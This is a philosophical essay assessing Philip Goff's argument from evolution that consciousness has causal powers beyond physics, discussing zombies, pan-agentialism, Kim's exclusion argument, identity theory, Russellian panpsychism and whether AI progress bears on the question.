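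Rejecting reductionism would not by itself show that consciousness has causal powers, either. Goff mentions two other challenges to reductionism. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that the free will of conscious organisms helps determine what happens in their brains, over and above the laws of physics. The chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker argue that microscopic equations leave out a kind of memory in nature that guides the construction of complex molecules. Mitchell's view would help Goff if it were right, but Cronin and Walker's could be right even if consciousness did nothing.

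### A robot is not a zombie

Premises 2 and 3 sound alike, but they compare a conscious animal with different things. Premise 2 compares it with mechanisms that do the same job in another way, such as the robot gripper that lets go of a hot pan. Premise 3 compares it with a zombie, which is an exact physical copy. If a zombie whose particles obey the usual laws would still drop the pan, then the person's pain does nothing. The gripper doesn't show this, because one mechanism can do a job in one system while a different mechanism does it in another. Octopuses, for example, carry oxygen with a copper-based protein instead of haemoglobin, but that doesn't mean haemoglobin does nothing in people.

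In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), Flanagan and Polger defended "conscious inessentialism", the thesis that any intelligent activity people perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. But they insisted that consciousness may still be essential to the particular kind of intelligence people have. They suspected that it helps humans learn and has a large influence on their behaviour.

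Premise 2 does raise the historical question of why evolution produced conscious animals if unconscious ones would have done as well. Flanagan and Polger considered some popular answers and rejected them all. One was that a brain doing many things at once needs a single stream of consciousness to pass only the most important information to its control centre. That explains why the brain filters information, but not why the filtered information is conscious. Another was that lust gives animals an incentive to mate. But male luna moths fly for miles to a mate, guided by smell, and it is hard to say what experiencing the odour would add to detecting it chemically. A third was that feelings let animals learn about their own surroundings instead of relying on fixed responses. But computers learn, and people learn a good deal unconsciously.

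Still, natural selection acts only on variants that actually arise, and unconscious rivals to our ancestors may never have arisen. Flanagan and Polger wondered whether zombie hominids once competed with our ancestors and lost. If there were none, there is no victory to explain. And if some law of nature makes every brain with a certain organisation conscious, unconscious animals with such brains could never have appeared. Goff's argument requires that evolution could have produced unconscious designs from the bodies and nerve cells that early animals had, but Premise 2 is only that such designs are possible.

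The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, where Goff assumes that consciousness is something more than the activity of the particles. Physicalists think that pain is nothing more than that activity, so they can say that pain has the activity's effects, unless the exclusion argument succeeds against them. That argument holds that when a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, a mental cause contributes nothing to it.

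### Meaning zombies

Goff gives a second version of the argument in *Why?*, his 2023 book about whether the universe has a purpose. This version compares people with exact physical copies of themselves, so the objection about octopuses doesn't apply to it.

Goff distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding consists in how a system and its parts behave, and the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess had plenty of it. Experiential understanding is part of what it is like to be someone. A person who walks into a kitchen sees a pan, a stove and a door, not just patches of colour. Someone who gets a joke or follows a proof has a moment of seeing the point. Goff thinks an unconscious computer has no experiential understanding, however good its functional understanding.

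Knight-Jadczyk (2024), in *Why?*, a blog series with the same title as Goff's book, quotes Goff's introduction of the "meaning zombie". Unlike an ordinary zombie, which feels nothing, a meaning zombie has sensations such as colours, sounds and smells, but no experiential understanding of what they are or mean. Its experience is, for life, the "blooming, buzzing confusion" that William James attributed to babies. Its behaviour still develops normally, and as an adult it drops hot pans, laughs at jokes and would easily convince anyone that it was an ordinary person.

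In the book, Goff calls the reductionist view micro-reductionism. If it is true, a meaning zombie with the same particles as a person would behave the same way and leave as many children, so natural selection could not favor one over the other. Goff doesn't think any meaning zombies exist, but he asks why we are not all meaning zombies.

This version also fits his panpsychism better. In the article he asks why evolution produced any consciousness at all, which makes little sense if particles were conscious long before there was life. He can still ask why simple experiences became organised into an understanding of the world.

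This makes the thought experiment less convincing. Most people can imagine someone whose pain is missing, but it is much harder to imagine someone who cooks dinner and talks about the recipe while their experience of the kitchen is meaningless throughout. In real patients, losing the meaning goes with losing abilities. People with visual agnosia, often after a stroke, can see shapes and colours but fail to recognise common objects by sight. Brain damage explains both losses, so these patients don't refute Goff, but they aren't examples of losing one kind of understanding while keeping the other. A better example is repeating a word thirty times, after which it starts to sound like mere noise, though the speaker could still use it correctly. That gives some idea of what Goff has in mind, but it lasts a few seconds and affects one word.

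Physicalists can also accept that meaning zombies are imaginable but deny that they are possible, as they do with ordinary zombies. If experiential understanding is a brain process, then a copy of the brain has it too.

### Why Goff thinks that matter is rational

Goff first responds to the meaning zombie by rejecting micro-reductionism, so that experiential understanding can affect what people do. But it must also affect their behaviour in the right way. Suppose someone understands that the pan is hot, and this understanding has a new power to move particles in the brain. Nothing so far makes it likely that the particles will move in a way that opens the hand, rather than in a way that makes the person start singing. Goff thinks most conceivable physical systems would respond to their experiences in ways that had nothing to do with reason. Understanding would then not help people survive,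 so selection still could not favour it.

Goff's solution is pan-agentialism, the view that the roots of agency lie in the basic constituents of the physical world. On this view, matter is inherently disposed to respond rationally to whatever it experiences. Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024), a critical essay, quotes his claim that a particle has the same capacity for rational response as a tiger. A particle merely follows its inclinations, which Goff counts as rational because "it's rational to do what you feel like doing".

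He gets the inclinations from an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and are steered by a pilot wave. In his version, as a later post by Knight-Jadczyk sets out, the wave gives each particle a conscious inclination to move in a certain way, and the particle acts on it. Physicists' standard predictions describe the result. A more complex creature has the same capacity to respond, but it also understands its surroundings, so it can pursue things that are far away or in the future. Humans can also recognise that something is worth doing and choose between that judgement and their desires. Evolution therefore had to supply the understanding but not the tendency to act sensibly on it.

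Goff's *Panpsychism and Free Will* uses a principle he calls Desire Magnetism to explain why particles would behave regularly even if they are agents. A subject will inevitably do something if it has a strong inclination to do it, has no contrary inclination, knows it can do it, and has no grasp of reasons for or against. For example, a small child who wants the cheese on the table and can reach it will go for it unless something gets in the way. Particles always meet these conditions. Goff writes that they are free but "too stupid to do anything other than follow their inclinations". The principle can also cover events that happen only with some probability, if the particle's power is, say, to produce one result nine times in ten and another the rest of the time.

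Goff contrasts the child with Anushka, an adult who craves the cheese but thinks she ought to be vegan. Even the perfect predictor could not work out whether she will follow the craving or the judgement. The laws of physics describe how particles respond to their own inclinations, whereas Anushka is responding to what she takes to be a reason. This is strong emergence, because the part of her brain associated with consciousness acts as a single thing with causal powers of its own. Goff says her choice still has a physical cause, since for a panpsychist an action of her mind is an action of her brain. He denies only that particle-level causes are sufficient.

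In the paper, Goff argues only that people who already believe in this kind of free will should take seriously the idea that particles have it too. Otherwise, they have to accept one kind of causation in people and a completely different kind everywhere else. He does not try to show that anyone has such powers, so any positive reason to believe that brains depart from physics has to come from elsewhere. The argument from evolution could provide one.

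Mapping Ignorance objects that "because it feels like doing it" is a pseudo-explanation, like the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This seems right for particles. We infer an electron's supposed inclinations only from movements that physicists can already predict, and positing the inclinations predicts no further movement. The objection is less fair for brains, because Goff says that some movements will differ from the standard predictions, and this could turn out to be false. But pan-agentialism doesn't specify which movements will differ or by how much.

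Raymond Tallis, a philosopher and former doctor, finds it implausible that basic particles are aware of what they are doing. In *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose?*, he thinks that purposes make sense only in the lives of conscious beings like us. Goff has a partial answer, since he doesn't claim that particles know what they bring about. A particle's options might appear to it simply as "DO!". But the less a particle grasps, the less its behaviour resembles a tiger's. If something understands nothing and never does otherwise, it is hard to see what calling its response rational adds to saying that it follows a law.

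The evolutionary argument also doesn't require pan-agentialism, even if it succeeds. Someone could accept that brains have new powers and add a basic law that understanding leads to sensible behaviour in brains, without extending that law to electrons. Goff prefers pan-agentialism because he considers it simpler.

### What is left for consciousness to do?

Premise 2 and step 5 of Goff's argument seem to contradict each other. Premise 2 says that an unconscious mechanism could produce any adaptive behaviour. Step 5 says that conscious animals might survive better because they do things that mere mechanisms don't do. Suppose that consciousness lets a deer bolt at just the right moment, through brain activity that physics alone would not have produced. According to premise 2, some unconscious circuit could have made a deer bolt at the same moment, so why did evolution produce the conscious deer?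 Goff put this question to reductionists, but it also applies to his own theory.

His best reply is that premise 2 holds only if reductionism is true. He can grant the premise to reductionists to show that their view leads to a mystery, then reject it along with their view. The article supports this reading, since right after calling the evolution of consciousness a deep mystery, he corrects himself and says it is a mystery under the reductionist paradigm.

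I think the reply removes the contradiction but changes what the argument needs. Premise 2 is no longer needed, because premise 3 already implies that consciousness makes no difference if reductionism is true. Goff also has to hold that there is some adaptive behaviour that no unconscious mechanism could produce, or at least none that evolution could have reached. He suggests that conscious organisms respond freely on the basis of their awareness. That describes how they act, but it doesn't let us identify a task that a conscious animal can do and an unconscious one can't.

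Goff could fall back on a claim about efficiency. Perhaps an unconscious mechanism can do everything a conscious animal does, but only with more parts or more energy. Selection would then favour consciousness even if premise 2 were true. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, far less than the computers behind the best AI systems, but this doesn't establish his claim, because brains and computer chips differ in many ordinary ways that affect energy use. Brains store information in the same connections that process it, while computers spend a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor. To support Goff, someone would have to show that a brain uses less energy than its own nerve cells would need to do the same work under the usual laws.

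### Machines as evidence

In support of premise 2, Goff writes that rapid progress in AI and robotics has made it clear that extremely complex behaviour can exist without any experience. He makes a similar point in an interview with Big Think, and asks why natural selection did not make complicated biological robots that track their surroundings and respond appropriately without being conscious.

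The biologist Richard Dawkins raised the same question in May 2026, after conversing with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. If Claude is unconscious, he asked, why was natural selection not content with "competent zombies"? According to a reply in Quillette (2026), consciousness is for getting glucose into the body, and so for survival and reproduction, not for computation. This doesn't answer the question. Yeast also takes in glucose and reproduces, presumably without feeling anything, so an animal's need for food doesn't explain why it is conscious. Dawkins reached no firm conclusion, as Jerry Coyne notes in *Dawkins* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026).

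Both Goff's question and Dawkins's depend on AI systems being unconscious. Progress in AI cannot have made this clear, because progress consists of machines doing more, and Goff thinks that what a machine does can occur with or without experience. There are other reasons to believe it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. But experts disagree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that neither the experts nor anyone else knows whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious. He points out that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, argued in 2017 with two collaborators that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes.

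Seth's view is also less useful to Goff than it looks. If being alive is what makes things conscious, then computer chips are unconscious. But evolution acts only on living things, and perhaps it could not have produced a living creature with our abilities that felt nothing. The success of unconscious chips would then be little evidence that such an animal was possible.

Seth has since written in *Nature*, with the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. The cognitive neuroscientist Fleming (2026) objects in *Unconscious by default?* that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function at all. On that definition, anything a machine does counts as more intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness, so they have ruled out conscious AI by argument rather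 than experiment. The same objection applies to Goff's use of AI. Fleming adds that if consciousness might depend on details of biology, so might planning and imagination, and only research can show whether they do.

If Goff is right that AI systems are unconscious, then everything they learn to do is something that doesn't need consciousness, which shortens the list of abilities that new causal powers could explain. That list has become much shorter since 2023. Fleming, writing in December 2026, calls the previous few weeks' advances in mathematics staggering, and says that today's models have capacities that we firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago. Mathematics is an awkward case for Goff because following a proof is one of his own examples of experiential understanding. If a machine without experiential understanding can do new mathematics, then such understanding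 isn't necessary for doing it.

Goff might reply that machines get their abilities from the writing of conscious people. The philosopher Todd Moody put forward an earlier version of this idea in 1994. He argued that zombies raised among us could learn to talk about dreams and feelings, but a planet of zombies would never invent such words. Flanagan and Polger answered that it could. Zombies that noticed each other bumping into trees might start shouting a warning, and then need a word for having one's light sensors pointed the right way. They might well call it "seeing". A chatbot's fluent talk about feelings doesn't settle this dispute, because the chatbot was trained on human writing and so is like a zombie raised among us. A better test would be to train a system on text with every mention of experience removed, and see whether it invented such words. Goff's reply is weaker for mathematics,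 though, since a machine can't copy a result that nobody has found before.

The abilities that machines lack do not obviously help Goff either. No machine has fed, repaired and reproduced itself in the wild for generations. But bacteria and plants do this, and most people believe they have no experience. Goff needs something conscious animals do that machines, plants and unconscious nerve circuits could not do even in combination.

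Goff would have a bigger problem if some AI systems were conscious. Their chips work because each transistor behaves as engineers expect from ordinary physics, and a copy of the program running on other hardware does essentially the same things. A conscious chatbot would therefore have no new causal powers, at least none that affected its behaviour. Evolution could then have produced conscious animals without such powers too. So Goff has to say that AI systems are unconscious, even though each new task they can do is one fewer that consciousness might have been needed for.

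### What the argument has to show

A defender of the argument has to establish five claims to get from evolution to new causal powers. They are largely independent, so evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

1. Consciousness has physical effects. Epiphenomenalists deny this, and the strongest evidence against them is that people talk about their experiences.
2. Ordinary physical causation cannot supply these effects. It isn't enough that zombies or meaning zombies are imaginable. Pain and understanding must not be physical processes that already have the effects in question.
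3. New causal powers would explain the facts about evolution better than the alternatives do. The facts include both that consciousness exists and that feelings fit behaviour, and the explanation must not simply assume that the powers are useful.
4. Such powers fit what physicists and neuroscientists already know. Brains consist of ordinary particles, so any departures must be too small, too rare or too confined to certain brain processes for anyone to have noticed them.
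5. The powers raised fitness, and did so from early on. The first conscious animals probably had small brains and no opinions about veganism. If consciousness spread because of its new powers, the powers must already have helped those animals to find food, escape predators or reproduce.

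## Could consciousness affect behaviour without adding anything to physics?

Most physicalists think that pains have effects and that the particles in a brain obey the usual laws, and they see no conflict between the two. The best argument for a conflict comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. He aimed it at people who think the mind is something over and above the brain but still has effects. Goff's argument from evolution depends on the same reasoning, although Goff and Kim draw very different conclusions.

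### The exclusion argument

Suppose someone burns a hand on a pan, and the pain makes them afraid of the pan. Kim (2006), in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues*, asks how a mental state could do this if it isn't itself a brain state but only arises from one. Let P be the brain state behind the pain and P* the brain state behind the fear. His argument then goes like this:

1. Whenever a brain is in P*, the person is afraid, whatever happened beforehand.
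2. So the pain can cause the fear only by causing P*. People take ibuprofen for the same reason: to change a feeling, they have to change the bodily state it depends on.
3. Whenever a brain is in P, the person is in pain.
4. P is therefore enough for the pain, and the pain is enough for P*, so P is enough for P*.
5. P already accounts for P*, and the pain has nothing left to do.

Kim rejects the idea that P causes the pain and the pain then causes P*, because the pain is present whenever P is and is not a later event that P produces. He also doesn't see how the pain could affect the body by a separate route that bypasses the nerve cells.

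Kim thought his argument also defeated strong emergence, but it is less convincing there. A strong emergentist can agree that P always leads to P*, but say this happens only because P gives rise to a pain, which then moves particles in ways that the ordinary physical laws would not. To refute this, the argument has to assume causal closure, so that P would have led to P* under the ordinary laws anyway.

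If closure holds, prior physical events fix everything a body does. If consciousness is also distinct from brain states, and bodily movements do not routinely have two sufficient causes, then consciousness does not move bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the problem as a conflict between four individually plausible claims, and philosophers disagree about which one to give up.

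| Claim | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Consciousness affects behaviour | Epiphenomenalists |
| Prior physical events are enough to fix all behaviour | Interactionists and strong emergentists |
| Consciousness is distinct from anything physical | Physicalists who identify it with brain states and, in their own way, Russellian panpsychists |
| Effects do not routinely have two sufficient causes | Philosophers who accept double causation |

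Double causation does happen, as when a house burns down because someone drops a match in the garbage at the moment lightning strikes the roof. It would be a remarkable coincidence if something like this happened every time anyone did anything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes E. J. Lowe's reply that it would be no coincidence if the mind depends systematically on the body. Eugene Mills also defends double causation, arguing that either cause of a bodily movement would have produced it without the other.

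Even if this is coherent, it doesn't help to explain how consciousness evolved. If the nerve cells would have produced the movement without the pain, selection could not have favoured the pain for its effects, any more than it could under Huxley's theory.

### Goff's argument runs it backwards

In his Scientific American article, Goff writes that reductionists think behaviour is settled at the level of particles, "making it irrelevant whether or not consciousness pops up at higher levels". This does not follow from what reductionists believe about particles. A wheel's atoms settle whether it will roll, but its roundness is still relevant, because roundness is just the way those atoms are arranged. Consciousness is irrelevant only if it is distinct from the particles' activity and the particles' effects do not have a second cause.

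Goff therefore needs Kim's reasoning, but he uses it to reject closure. He holds that consciousness affects behaviour, because otherwise selection could not have favoured it, and that it is distinct from what physicists describe. Physicalists can agree that consciousness affects behaviour but keep closure, and conclude that consciousness is not distinct from what physicists describe.

Evolution supports only one of the claims in this dispute, that consciousness has effects, and physicalists already believe that. The choice between Goff and the physicalists depends on whether it is more doubtful that physics is closed or that a pain could not be a brain state. The evidence on closure comes from physics and neuroscience, and the case that pain is distinct from brain activity comes from the zombie and Mary's room thought experiments. Natural selection has no bearing on either. If the zombie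 thought experiment fails to show that pain is distinct from brain activity, Goff's argument fails too, so it cannot independently support the same conclusion.

### If a pain is a brain state

A physical property cannot exclude a mental property as a cause of behaviour if the two are the same property, just as the fact that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* does not prevent Samuel Clemens from having written it. Robb (2013) defends this kind of answer to Kim in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*.

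The same answer works for evolution. The warmth and weight of a polar bear's coat are different features, so selection could favour the warmth despite the weight. But if a pain is a certain kind of brain activity, selection cannot favour the activity without favouring the pain. Pain would then have evolved because of what that activity does, and would be neither an idle by-product nor an extra force in the brain.

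Octopuses may feel pain too, which is a difficulty for this view because their nervous systems are built very differently from ours. If pain were one particular kind of human brain activity, no octopus could have it. Many physicalists therefore identify pain with a higher-level pattern that different nervous systems can share. Kim would find such a pattern the way chemists explain why water is cohesive. He would define pain by its causal role and look for whatever fills that role in each species. Any particular pain then has exactly the causal powers of the state that fills the role in that animal.

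Kim did not think a definition of this kind captures how pain feels. His own argument then implies that the painfulness of pain has no effects, which he largely accepted. Physicalists who reject this conclusion can say, with Dennett, that such a definition leaves nothing out. Or they can say that the feeling is identical to the brain activity even though nobody can deduce one from the other, just as Clark Kent is Superman although Lois Lane thinks they are two men.

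A pattern of particles can have effects without adding anything to physics. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, gives the example of a one-kilogram vase on his desk, which would scatter molecules in every direction if it fell from his second-floor office to the pavement. No part of the vase has that mass, so the whole vase has causal powers that none of its parts have. Yet the perfect predictor, knowing only the particles and their laws, would know where every fragment went.

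A whole can also affect its own parts. When a bird flies across a garden, the movement of the whole bird helps determine where its tail will be a second later. Kim finds nothing mysterious in this, as long as the effect comes after the cause. He doubts that a whole could give its parts, at a given instant, the properties that make the whole what it is at that instant. Physicalists do not need this kind of simultaneous effect, since a pain can affect what the brain does next.

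### Why the cook fetches a cloth

A cook picks up a hot iron pan by its handle. Receptors in her skin signal to the spinal cord, and a reflex there pulls her hand away before she feels anything. The pain therefore does not cause this movement, though philosophers often say it does. A moment later, activity spreads through several areas of her brain, and the burn hurts. That activity strengthens connections between cells that respond to the sight of the pan and cells that hold back a reaching hand. The next evening she sees the pan, hesitates and fetches a cloth.

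A complete physical explanation of why she fetched it would have to follow an enormous number of particles. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, puts the number in a human brain at about 10²⁷. The explanation that the burn hurt is much less detailed, but such explanations are often more informative because they identify what the outcome depended on.

If we reran the two evenings with one calcium ion somewhere else, or with a slightly different set of cells firing when she was burned, she would still fetch the cloth. If a drug kept her brain from entering any state of that general kind, she would probably reach for the bare handle again. Her caution depended on the pattern and hardly at all on which particles made it up. Some philosophers, including James Woodward, think causation is this kind of dependence, in which changing one thing would reliably change another.

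Critics accept that the cook's caution depends on the pain, but say this is only because the pain depends on firing cells, which are the real cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter test, which removes the mental property while holding all the physical ones fixed. The cook would then still fetch the cloth, so the pain seems to have done nothing.

But a cook who has lost her pain and kept every physical property is a zombie. If pain is a pattern in the firing of her cells, nobody could remove it and leave the firing as it was, any more than they could remove the roundness of a wheel and leave every atom in place. The test therefore works only against people who already believe that pain is something more than such a pattern.

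Carroll describes the relation slightly differently. On his view, physicists' talk of fields and everyday talk of feelings are two vocabularies for the same situation, and many arrangements of particles count as the same conscious state. If we learn that someone is conscious of being watched, we can predict a good deal about what they will do without knowing anything about their neurons. Carroll prefers to say that brain states "correspond" to conscious states, not that they are conscious states. Correspondence alone would not show that feelings affect behaviour, since epiphenomenalists also believe that brain states and feelings correspond. On Carroll's view, feelings have effects because both vocabularies describe the same thing.

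Selection also depends more on the pattern than on the particles. Genes that build brains in which burns produce this kind of activity will tend to spread, whichever cells take part. If the activity is the pain, this answers the existence question. Animals came to feel pain because they evolved brains that work this way, which helped them survive.

### Which effects depend on the pain?

In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, the neurologist Chirapat Ukachoke (2026) examines the order of events in a similar accident, in which someone spills hot water on a foot. Ukachoke reports no new experiments, but uses what neuroscientists know about the pain pathway to work out which events the pain could have caused.

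Several reactions begin before the pain does, or while the brain is still producing it. Nerve endings in the skin release chemicals that turn it red, and the spinal cord jerks the leg away. The person flinches, cries out and turns towards the foot, and their heart beats faster. A cause cannot come after its effect, so the pain starts none of these reactions, though it might alter the later stages of some. The pain arises when several brain areas, including the insula and parts of the cortex that process touch, combine their signals.

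Ukachoke divides what follows into two groups. Experiencing the pain, comparing it with other pains, remembering it and reporting it all concern what it feels like. These depend on the pain, and their content varies with it, so people report a stabbing pain as stabbing and a burning pain as burning. Looking at the injury, working out what caused it and planning how to avoid another one do not obviously depend on how the pain feels. Ukachoke thinks these could in principle go on without it, as they seem to in robots that respond to damage. How much the pain influences them in people is an open question.

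Ukachoke concludes that pain has effects in a "restricted, information-based sense". On this view, pain exerts no force, and the nerve cells do all the mechanical work. Pain contributes information about what it is like, which the brain needs to produce memories or reports of it. Ukachoke says that consciousness adds no outputs beyond those of the neural system and that the causal closure of physics stays intact.

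This is hard to distinguish from epiphenomenalism unless the pain and the information are the same thing. Ukachoke accepts that the signal passing between brain areas must specify whether the pain is burning or stabbing. If it does, the signal seems to be enough to produce the right report. Ukachoke replies that a healthy brain would not normally generate information about a pain that had not occurred. That is plausible, but it shows only that the pain and the signal occur together. An epiphenomenalist would expect this too, since on that view the same brain process produces both.

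Ukachoke also argues that epiphenomenalism is false, because an inert pain would play no part in making us experience it and so could not be the pain we experience. But this treats the experience as a further event that the pain has to cause. Epiphenomenalists can say that having a pain and experiencing it are the same thing, so the pain doesn't have to cause anything for us to feel it.

Ukachoke leaves open what a pain is, but thinks the simplest view is that it is identical to the information about it that neural circuits carry. In that case the pain has all the effects that the information has, and the exclusion argument doesn't apply. But this is weak emergence under another name, because the pain is a pattern in the brain and the particles follow their usual laws. If the pain is something further, Ukachoke has to say either that it moves particles off their predicted paths, which Ukachoke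 denies, or that the neural signal would have done everything without it. The analysis shows how much of our reaction to injury happens without pain, but it doesn't identify a new kind of causation.

It also makes the evolution of pain harder to explain than Ukachoke suggests. The paper proposes that consciousness may have beneficial effects, which could explain why it was selected. But the most obviously useful reactions are pulling away, which happens before the pain, and avoiding the danger in future, which on Ukachoke's account could happen without pain. Remembering how bad a burn felt may well make someone more careful, but reporting the feeling would be no use to a fish. Identity theorists avoid the problem because they do not have to find a useful task that only the feeling could perform. They need only say that the brain activity behind the cook's caution was a pain, even if a robot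 could learn the same lesson in another way.

### The question that identity leaves

Even if the physicalist is right about the cook, the hard problem seems to remain, because the same activity in her brain could apparently have felt like an itch or like nothing.

In *Neurobiological emergentism*, the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg (2025) distinguishes the gap between describing an experience and having it from the question of why particular brain states feel as they do. Physicalists can deal with the gap fairly easily, because even a complete description of the cook's brain does not put the reader's brain into the same state.

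Feinberg believes that ordinary biological emergence can also explain why particular states feel as they do. He proposes that life went through three stages. Single-celled organisms, which appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, could sense their surroundings but felt nothing. Animals with simple nervous systems, which lived about 570 million years ago, came close to feeling. Full sentience then evolved separately in several groups, including vertebrates, arthropods and the ancestors of octopuses, as their brains gained more neurons and more levels that influenced one another. This is a reasonable hypothesis about when feeling began and which animals have it, but the number of neurons or levels doesn't obviously explain why one pattern of activity feels like burning and another like tickling.

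Some identity theorists answer that an identity needs no explanation. Samuel Clemens had reasons for adopting a pen name, but there is no further reason why he and Mark Twain are the same man. They are right about this, but people who accept an ordinary identity can usually see how one thing accounts for everything they knew about the other. The properties of H₂O molecules, for example, explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Nobody can yet explain in this way why the cook's brain activity hurts, so physicalists have to accept that identity without such an explanation.

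This is a real weakness, but new causal powers would not remove it, because they would not explain why anything feels as it does. If pain moved particles off their usual paths, we could still ask why a state with that power hurts. Whether such powers could help to explain why feelings fit behaviour is a separate question.

### If charge is a form of consciousness

Russellian panpsychists have another way to give consciousness effects without changing physics. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff says that the physical properties of particles, such as mass, spin and charge, are forms of consciousness. On this view, a very simple kind of experience makes two electrons repel each other. The exclusion argument doesn't apply, because the physical cause and the conscious cause are the same. Goff's view differs from physicalism because it treats consciousness as the underlying nature of what physicists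 describe, rather than as one physical process among others.

Carroll objects that charge is a poor model for consciousness. An electron's charge affects how the electron moves and never changes, whereas experiences change constantly. Goff replies that he isn't comparing consciousness with charge. If charge is a form of consciousness, then the effects of charge are effects of consciousness. A human experience changes because the brain does, but a very simple mind might have the same experience forever.

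Carroll also argues that if physical states lead to mental states, which lead to behaviour, then we can leave out the middle step and lose nothing. Goff replies that the mental state and the physical state are the same thing, so there is no middle step to leave out. Goff's reply is more convincing, because Carroll's chain misdescribes Goff's view.

Carroll makes a stronger case in his 2021 blog post *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, which compares two worlds. One contains only physical stuff that obeys the Core Theory. The other is made of consciousness, but everything in it, including every electron, behaves in exactly the same way. People in both worlds fall in love, cry at funerals, write books about consciousness and insist that they have inner experiences. The same arrangements of particles produce their words in both worlds.

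Carroll draws two conclusions from this comparison. First, a person's insistence that they are conscious is no evidence that they live in the world made of consciousness, since they would say the same in the other one. Second, a consciousness that has no effect on behaviour is not the one he wanted to explain, because falling in love plainly changes how people behave. He therefore thinks that the zombie thought experiment, which philosophers usually use against physicalism, supports physicalism. He acknowledges that several philosophers, including Katalin Balog and Keith Frankish, made similar arguments before him.

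The argument is good against anyone whose only evidence is what people say. Goff thinks that we know our own experiences directly, and with more certainty than anything we learn by observation. But a physicalist can accept this, because we would directly know only that we have experiences, not that a purely physical world would lack them. In his earlier paper, Carroll admits that people find zombies conceivable only if they find physicalism about consciousness inconceivable, so an argument in either direction is unlikely to persuade the other side.

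Goff replies that consciousness could still cause behaviour in the world that is made of it, even if something else causes the same behaviour in the other world. He compares this with software, which can run on different kinds of hardware but always needs some hardware. Carroll answers with two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and the other on an iron table of the same shape. The iron does hold up its cup, but the fact that the table is iron doesn't explain why the cup stays off the floor, because a wooden table would have held it up just as well.

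The iron is a cause here, whatever Carroll says about its value as an explanation, because the cup would fall if someone took the iron away and put nothing in its place. Goff argues in *Putting Consciousness First* that a science of behaviour leaves out what things are made of, so assuming that it gives the whole story begs the question. A Russellian could also object to the comparison, because Carroll specifies his physical world only by how things in it behave. That is like describing a table's shape and strength without saying that it is made of anything, and a table made of nothing could not hold up a cup.

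But Carroll's analogy is damaging to the Russellian view when applied to evolution. Natural selection can favour sturdy tables over wobbly ones, because cups fall off wobbly tables, but it cannot favour iron tables over wooden ones if both hold cups equally well. So the Russellian cannot say that animals evolved to be made of conscious matter because it worked better than some unconscious alternative. The Russellian can only answer that animals are made of conscious matter because there was no other kind. That explains why living things contain consciousness of some kind, but not why they have experiences like ours.

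It also leaves open whether the cook's pain affects anything. Goff says that the simple consciousness of particles is responsible for all causation at the fundamental level, "if anything is". If her pain consists of vast numbers of these tiny experiences, as a wheel consists of atoms, then it shares in their effects. But a panpsychist who says this has to solve the combination problem. If her pain is instead a further experience alongside the tiny ones, the exclusion argument applies again, with the tiny experiences in place of the nerve cells. Goff's other form of panpsychism escapes this by giving the whole brain causal powers of its own, but then some particles in her brain must move in ways that the Core Theory does not predict.

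## Would new causal powers explain why feelings fit behaviour?

Suppose Goff is right, and the cook's pain moves particles in her brain in ways that the Core Theory does not predict. The next evening she sees the pan, hesitates and fetches a cloth. The new power explains why the pain affected what she did, but it does not yet explain why the pain made her careful. A feeling that can move particles might just as well have made her grab the handle again.

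Even if feelings affect behaviour, natural selection on those effects is not enough to explain why feelings fit behaviour. James thought it was, since animals that enjoyed harmful things would soon have died. But his argument assumes that pleasure makes animals approach things and pain makes them back away. In a species where these effects were reversed, selection would favour the members that found food painful and fire pleasant, because they would eat, avoid fire and leave plenty of offspring.

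William Robinson (not the Robinson of the paper on spandrels) criticised James's argument in 2007, and Corabi's *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014) concluded that no argument of this kind works. The two disagree about much else, but Robinson's *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014) accepts Corabi's main point about interactionism, that selection can operate through a law that pain leads to avoidance but cannot explain why that is the law. Robinson still calls James's argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain the fit between feelings and behaviour another way or show that their rivals cannot explain it either.

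### Nine ways to pair feelings with behaviour

A simple calculation illustrates the objection. Suppose that pain is tied to avoidance, pursuit or neither, that pleasure is tied to one of the same three, and that all nine combinations are equally likely at first. "Tied to avoidance" means that the feeling causes avoidance if feelings have effects, or that the brain activity behind the feeling causes it if feelings are inert. Either way, selection then determines which things an animal avoids and which it pursues, so harmful things will hurt and useful things will please only if pain is tied to avoidance and pleasure to pursuit. The probability of that combination is 1/9 if feelings are inert, and still 1/9 if all we know is that feelings have some effect.

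Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance that feelings are inert and a 45% chance that they have effects, and keeps the last 10% for a view discussed later. Each 45% is split equally among nine combinations, so each combination gets 5%. When this person learns how feelings fit behaviour, they can rule out eight combinations on each side. That leaves 5% for each of these two views, so the evidence favours neither.

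A strong emergentist could propose a law that pain makes brains avoid things and pleasure makes them pursue things. This raises the probability that feelings fit behaviour from 1/9 to 1. But the law is one of nine equally likely candidates, so it starts out nine times less likely than the general claim of strong emergence, which cancels the gain. An epiphenomenalist can do the same with a law that avoidance circuits produce pain.

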